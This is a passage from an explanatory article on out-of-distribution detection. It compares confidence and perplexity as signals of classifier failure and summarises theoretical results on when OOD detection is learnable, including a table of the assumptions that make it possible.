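Where accuracy rose, the classifier's probabilities barely detected the shift or ranked the new text as slightly more familiar. Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the AUROC is .83 for top probability and .20 for perplexity. The classifier's uncertainty therefore tracked the loss of accuracy fairly well, while perplexity mostly reflected the change in the text itself. The pairs come from six datasets, so the exact correlations do not mean much.

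The harmless shifts were easy to detect. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on examples of both datasets, separated every pair with an AUROC of at least .967. RoBERTa's probabilities would be a poor way to tell whether the source of the text had changed, but because they didn't flag these harmless shifts, they would suit someone who wanted a warning of errors.

The ranking of the two methods reversed on new categories. Top probability scored .789 on unseen news categories, compared with .602 for perplexity, and .888 on unseen types of Wikipedia article, compared with .754. The classifier had no correct label to give for these inputs, so predicting failure was the same task as detecting unfamiliarity.

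Predicting failure is still the harder aim when it matters most. If a model confidently classifies an unfamiliar image of a dog as a truck, its probabilities reveal neither that the image is unfamiliar nor that the answer is wrong. Trying to fix this by making the model uncertain about unfamiliar images can cause new errors. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a collection of other images, it became better at detecting most of the new classes they tested, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

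### When OOD detection is learnable

The failures above concern particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method could work in general. Under their definition, based on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID training data, gets as close as we like to the best available detector. The algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, without seeing any OOD examples.

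With no restrictions on the pairs, this is impossible. One reason is that the distributions may overlap. Suppose 10% of ID photographs and 50% of OOD photographs are blurred, and blur is the only clue. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, 990 ID photographs and 50 OOD photographs are blurred, so the detector should accept blurred photographs. If half the inputs are OOD, 500 ID photographs and 2,500 OOD photographs are blurred, so it should flag them. The ID training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to choose between the two detectors.

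AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for it. In the bell-curve example, ranking the numbers from low to high gives an AUROC of .92 if the OOD inputs are centred on 2, but .08 if they are centred on −2. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so they provide no basis for choosing between this ranking and its reverse.

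Detection can still be unlearnable when OOD and familiar inputs don't overlap. However many training examples an algorithm has, the OOD inputs could all lie in a gap between familiar inputs that is smaller than the spaces between those examples. Fang and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks, a basic type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

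Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that make the task possible in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The most intuitive is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least some known distance apart. An algorithm can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows.

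Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs are always more than 0.1 away from them. If the detector divides this range into ten equal parts and accepts every part that contains a training example, then with 1,000 training examples it will wrongly flag at most about 0.4% of familiar inputs on average. But the number of parts multiplies with each extra coordinate, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so by the same calculation raw images would require an impossible amount of data.

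Garov and Chaudhuri also separated two versions of learnability. In the stricter version, the number of training examples needed for a given error is fixed in advance. In the weaker one, it can depend on the data, and the algorithm has to recognise when it has enough. All the rows below assume that ID and OOD inputs do not overlap:

| Further assumption | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Learnable in the stricter sense? |
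|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID inputs have a known maximum spread |
| Known limit on how abruptly the ID or OOD density can change | Yes | Yes, if the ID inputs have a known maximum spread |
| ID inputs fill a region with no holes or dents, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same kind of region, with ID inputs spread over it as a density | Yes | No |

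The result in the first row also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists in a class of models simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The result in the third row is more encouraging because it allows some near-OOD detection without a minimum distance.

These theorems rule out a detector that succeeds on every permitted pair of distributions, including pairs that nobody is likely to meet. Detectors may still work in practice, and Fang and colleagues' positive results cover some image tasks with far-OOD data. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any ID distribution, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing, such as one containing only inputs that the detector accepts.

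Every detector trained only on familiar data therefore depends on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs are like. One such assumption is that unfamiliar inputs stay hard to learn, which fails for the mismatched MNLI pairs. ERD and LoD depend less on such assumptions because they train on a batch that may contain the OOD inputs.
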